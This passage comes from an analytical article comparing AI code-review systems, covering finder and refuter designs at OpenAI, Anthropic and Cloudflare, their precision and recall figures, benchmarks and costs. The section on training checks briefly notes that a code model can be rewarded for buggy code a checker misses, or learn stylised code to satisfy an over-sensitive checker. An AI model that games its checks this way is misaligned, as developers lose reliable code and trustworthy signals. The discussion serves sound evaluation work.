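The typo isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly there, because checking the comment takes more time than the correction saves. The bug-hunting prompts, by contrast, set the refuter's threshold at 1/3 for every finding, regardless of severity.

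The formula also shows what a refuter could add. If all 40 findings in the ten-defect example were possible crashes, showing the whole list would take up 80 more minutes of the team's time than it saved. Showing only the ten that the refuter doesn't reject would save 652 minutes, even though the refuter discards 1.2 real crashes on average.

OpenAI's reviewer has no separate refuter, but it can read the whole repository and run code, so it can check a suspected issue before reporting it. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the code change. Training specifically for review improved it further.

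Developers can shift the balance between precision and recall with instructions ranging from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. CriticGPT needed a search program to make the same adjustment. Trębacz and colleagues plot this tradeoff and find that GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision either, because an author may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment. Better figures are hard to get. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after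 an hour's work that Codex was right.

### Reviewing code from the same model

OpenAI uses the same model to write and review code, so the reviewer may miss the same problems the writer did. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing pull requests written entirely by Codex with those written by people. Review comments led to a code change 46% of the time on Codex's pull requests and 53% of the time on people's. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could reflect weaker comments on Codex's code, or people taking less care over code they didn't write.

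A second experiment varied how much compute the reviewer could use and tested it on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems. Its recall was lower on Codex's code than on human code, and also fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. A team that spends less on review would therefore lose the most recall on code written by its agents.

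Giving the reviewer more computing mainly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. A refuter is meant to do much of the same work, so letting one reviewer think for longer may provide some of the benefit of adding a second role. The test included only known bugs, so it can't measure how many new ones the extra thinking found.

### Why training checks can over-report

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train its code-writing models, and wants these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. No engineer has to read the false alarms during training, but the model can be rewarded for bad code if the checks miss a bug. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

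Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both purposes, because a model trained too hard to pass an over-sensitive checker could learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. So such a checker can do harm in training too, if it repeatedly penalises a good way of writing something. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addressed a related problem by penalising invented flaws, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe an equivalent.

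### Later changes to Codex

OpenAI has since limited Codex's reviews on GitHub to findings at its two highest priority levels. It also lets teams explain what matters to them by writing review rules in a file called AGENTS.md, and Codex can cite these rules in its findings (Srikanth, 2026, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*).

One rule protects the name of an internal notification that other software listens for, and specifies that the name matters "even while experimental". Without that wording, a refuter could easily dismiss a warning about renaming the notification, because the change looks like harmless tidying and the code labels the notification experimental. Written rules can therefore prevent false rejections as well as prompt new findings.

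In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to find when it had the rules, and 58.3% without them. Some improvement was inevitable, since many of the rules can't be guessed from the code. The test also included safe changes that resembled violations, but Srikanth gives no false alarm rate for them. He reports that broad rules easily created noise, and recommends testing each rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that is allowed, and an unrelated one.

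### Anthropic's finders and verifiers

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced Code Review on March 9. Several agents search a pull request in parallel for possible problems, then agents verify the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. People still decide whether to approve the change.

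The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system internally. The increase shows how much more feedback engineers got, but any reviewer that comments more often would raise the figure. Changes longer than 1,000 lines received findings 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 issues, while changes under 50 lines received them 31% of the time, with an average of 0.5. One finding concerned a single-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

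Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code*, a company spokesperson defined this as an engineer "actively resolving the comment without fixing it". The rate therefore leaves out false findings that engineers ignore, and precision could be below 99%. If 200 of 1,000 findings were false and engineers dismissed only eight of them, the rate would be 0.8% even though precision was 80%. The rate can also count real bugs that engineers dismiss as not worth fixing. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had not published a comparison with a list of bugs established by expert reviewers.

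The service now collects somewhat better evidence. Each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic uses the totals to adjust the reviewer, but ignored findings still go unrecorded. Teams can also write a REVIEW.md file, which goes to both the finding and the verifying agents. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests using the file to require a file and line number for any claim about how code behaves, much like the rule Qiu and Gill added to their critic's prompt. But a mistaken rule in this shared file could make both groups of agents overlook the same bug.

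A related command, which reviews code in the developer's own session, has an effort setting. The lowest level reports only the highest-confidence findings, while higher levels cover more but may raise more false alarms. For important changes, Anthropic offers a more thorough cloud review for $5 to $25 and promises that every reported finding is "independently reproduced and verified". Requiring reproduction should remove most false alarms, but it may also exclude real bugs that need unusual timing or equipment to trigger. Anthropic's documentation doesn't include the share of real findings lost this way.

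### Cloudflare's coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives a fuller account of a system in daily use. The company first tried existing AI review tools, many of which worked well but weren't flexible enough for an organisation of its size. It then prompted a model to find bugs in each change and got vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling that was already there. It now runs up to seven specialised finders, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinator acts as both refuter and judge. It merges duplicates, drops speculative findings and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain.

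The finders are also fairly strict. The security finder's instructions exclude theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and Cloudflare considers such exclusions the most valuable part of a prompt. This contradicts Anthropic's advice to ask for everything when a later step will filter the results. If the finder classified the profile-picture import tool as an unlikely route of attack, it could leave out a real bug like the one in that tool before the coordinator saw it.

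The coordinator runs on the most expensive models and accounts for about half the cost. Small changes get fewer agents, so the average cost is $0.20 for a trivial change and $1.68 for a full review. The average across all reviews is $1.19, and half finish in under four minutes.

From March 10 to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and produced 159,103 findings. That is about 1.2 findings per review, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low. Some findings may appear in the total more than once, because the coordinator must repeat any unfixed ones when it reviews a new version.

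Cloudflare writes that the security finder had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%. But its own table shows a higher share for the code quality finder, at 8.6% (6,460 of 74,898 findings). Nobody has published a check of how many findings were real, so these figures show only what the agents reported.

A person can force approval by writing "break glass", which happened on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. That isn't a false alarm rate, because the system approves most changes with only minor problems, so engineers have no reason to override it. The share of blocked changes that people forced through would be more useful, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many changes the system blocked. Some overrides were also probably for urgent fixes, whether or not the findings were right.

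Engineers can also act as refuters. If someone replies "I disagree" to a finding, the coordinator reads the explanation at the next review and either drops the finding or argues back. It accepts "won't fix" without argument.

### Pairs of reviewers and developers

The system in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* separates the two roles more sharply. A practitioner built it for a project with 22 services and has run it on more than 500 pull requests. Each service has a reviewer agent, told to flag problems aggressively, and a developer agent, told to defend the code with evidence. The developer agent labels each finding valid, invalid or ambiguous, and a person settles the ambiguous ones.

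In one case, a reviewer warned that a database query lacked the usual protection against reading other customers' data. The developer agent traced seven related files and found that all of them deliberately filtered by customer in another way. The final report lists such rejected findings with the reasons, so engineers can check them.

In a detailed sample of nine consecutive pull requests, the reviewers produced 112 findings. The developers accepted 101, rejected eight and called three ambiguous. The practitioner reports this as a precision of 90.2% and a false positive rate of about 7%, down from 30–60% with a single reviewer.

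These figures depend on the developer agents being right. A finding counts as false only if the developer agent disproves it, so a more lenient agent would produce a lower rate of false findings. Filtering can't explain the drop from 30–60% to 7%, because the 7% covers the reviewers' findings before any are removed. Either the specialised reviewers are better or the developer agents accept too many false findings.

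People check about 10% of the rejections each week, which might catch some false rejections. With eight rejections over two weeks, that is about one finding. The practitioner doesn't describe a similar audit of accepted findings. Engineers' objections partly substitute for one. If the same false alarm recurs on three or more pull requests, the system proposes a change to the agent's instructions, and the team's technical lead decides whether to adopt it.

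### Outside tests

The companies measure different things, so their figures can't show which design is better. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on the same 184 pull requests. The researchers turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automated tests that failed on the original code. A coding agent then revised the code according to each tool's review, and the tool got credit for every test the revised code passed.

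| Tool | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests that run the code passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

Claude Code led to fixes for about 28 more issues than Codex, but it made roughly 1,000 more comments, or about 36 for each extra issue. Many of those comments were probably worth reading, since human annotators considered 84% of a sample of 92 comments from all four tools useful.

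On the 42 tests that ran the code, Codex did as well as Claude Code while making a quarter as many comments. The other tests inspected the text of the code and could fail a tool for suggesting a different fix. The paper names the tool only as Claude Code and doesn't identify it as the multi-agent service, so these results don't quite compare one role with two.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested reviewers again on the 174 known bugs from their earlier benchmark, this time with three models as judges. The best agents found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A reviewer can therefore seem reliable to its users while missing nearly all of the known bugs.

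Low recall also makes a clean review weaker evidence that code is safe. If 20% of changes contain a bug and the reviewer finds a third of those bugs, a change with no comments still has about a 14% chance of containing one, even if the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Trębacz has already seen engineers at OpenAI start treating a clean review as proof that code is safe.

The new results also differ from the earlier finding that an agent adds noise when it revises its own review. In this test, revision without a separate refuter raised both the number of bugs found and the share of useful comments for all four models, though it used more computing. The tradeoff in the first version may therefore have depended on its prompts or its judge.

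### One role or two at the same cost

A fair comparison would give a single reviewer the same budget as a finder and refuter together. The studies on code don't quite do this. Qiu and Gill compared methods with different numbers of agents and rounds. Song gave each pair of reviewers two calls, but didn't record how much computing most of them used, and neither reviewer was a refuter.

Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared single agents with teams of specialists, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One comparison was between a team of 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of code quality, and a single agent with all their instructions in one prompt. In another, a single agent had all the tools for searching the code and detecting problems, while each agent on the team had some of the tools and could pass work to the others. The single agents did about as well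 as the teams or better, at lower cost.

That counts against splitting the search into many specialties, as Cloudflare does, more than against adding a refuter. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and other models scored the comments. Cloudflare's early trouble with a single prompt doesn't show that more agents work better, because the company also changed the models, tools and filtering when it added agents.

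*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents with a separate, cheaper critic did better than agents that rechecked their own work. The best critic design raised accuracy by 9.5 points on one benchmark, compared with 6.0 for the best self-checking design. On a set of software engineering tasks, the gains were 6.6 points with a critic and 6.2 with self-checking. The critic cost less in both cases. It worked best when given the task's requirements and the changes, but not a full record of how the agent had reached them.

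In two examples, the critic ran a case that the agent had overlooked and returned a failing result, which the agent used to fix its work. The critic is a finder with an execution check, so the experiment supports using a separate reviewer in a fresh context but doesn't test whether another agent should then try to refute the findings. The closest test of that step at equal cost is still *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, which found that settling existing criticisms of research papers worked better than searching for new ones.

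### More findings than fixes

Even with perfect filtering, someone has to fix the bugs. HackerOne paused its bounty fund because open-source projects couldn't fix bugs as fast as AI-assisted research found them.

Flaws are easier to fix during pull request review, because the author is still working on the code and can correct it before it is merged. When an audit finds a flaw in old code, a maintainer has to set aside other work, learn how that part of the program behaves, and prepare a release. Review tools can also offer to write the fix, and Anthropic's command already has an option to apply one. Somebody still has to review the fix, because models can approve faulty ones, as they did in Agarwal's libfuse search.

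Suppose a project receives the 40 findings from the ten-defect example every week and has time to fix five bugs. The refuter cuts the reports to read from 40 to ten, which may free some time for repairs. But 6.8 of those ten are real on average, so if the team still fixes only five a week, the backlog will grow by about 94 bugs a year.
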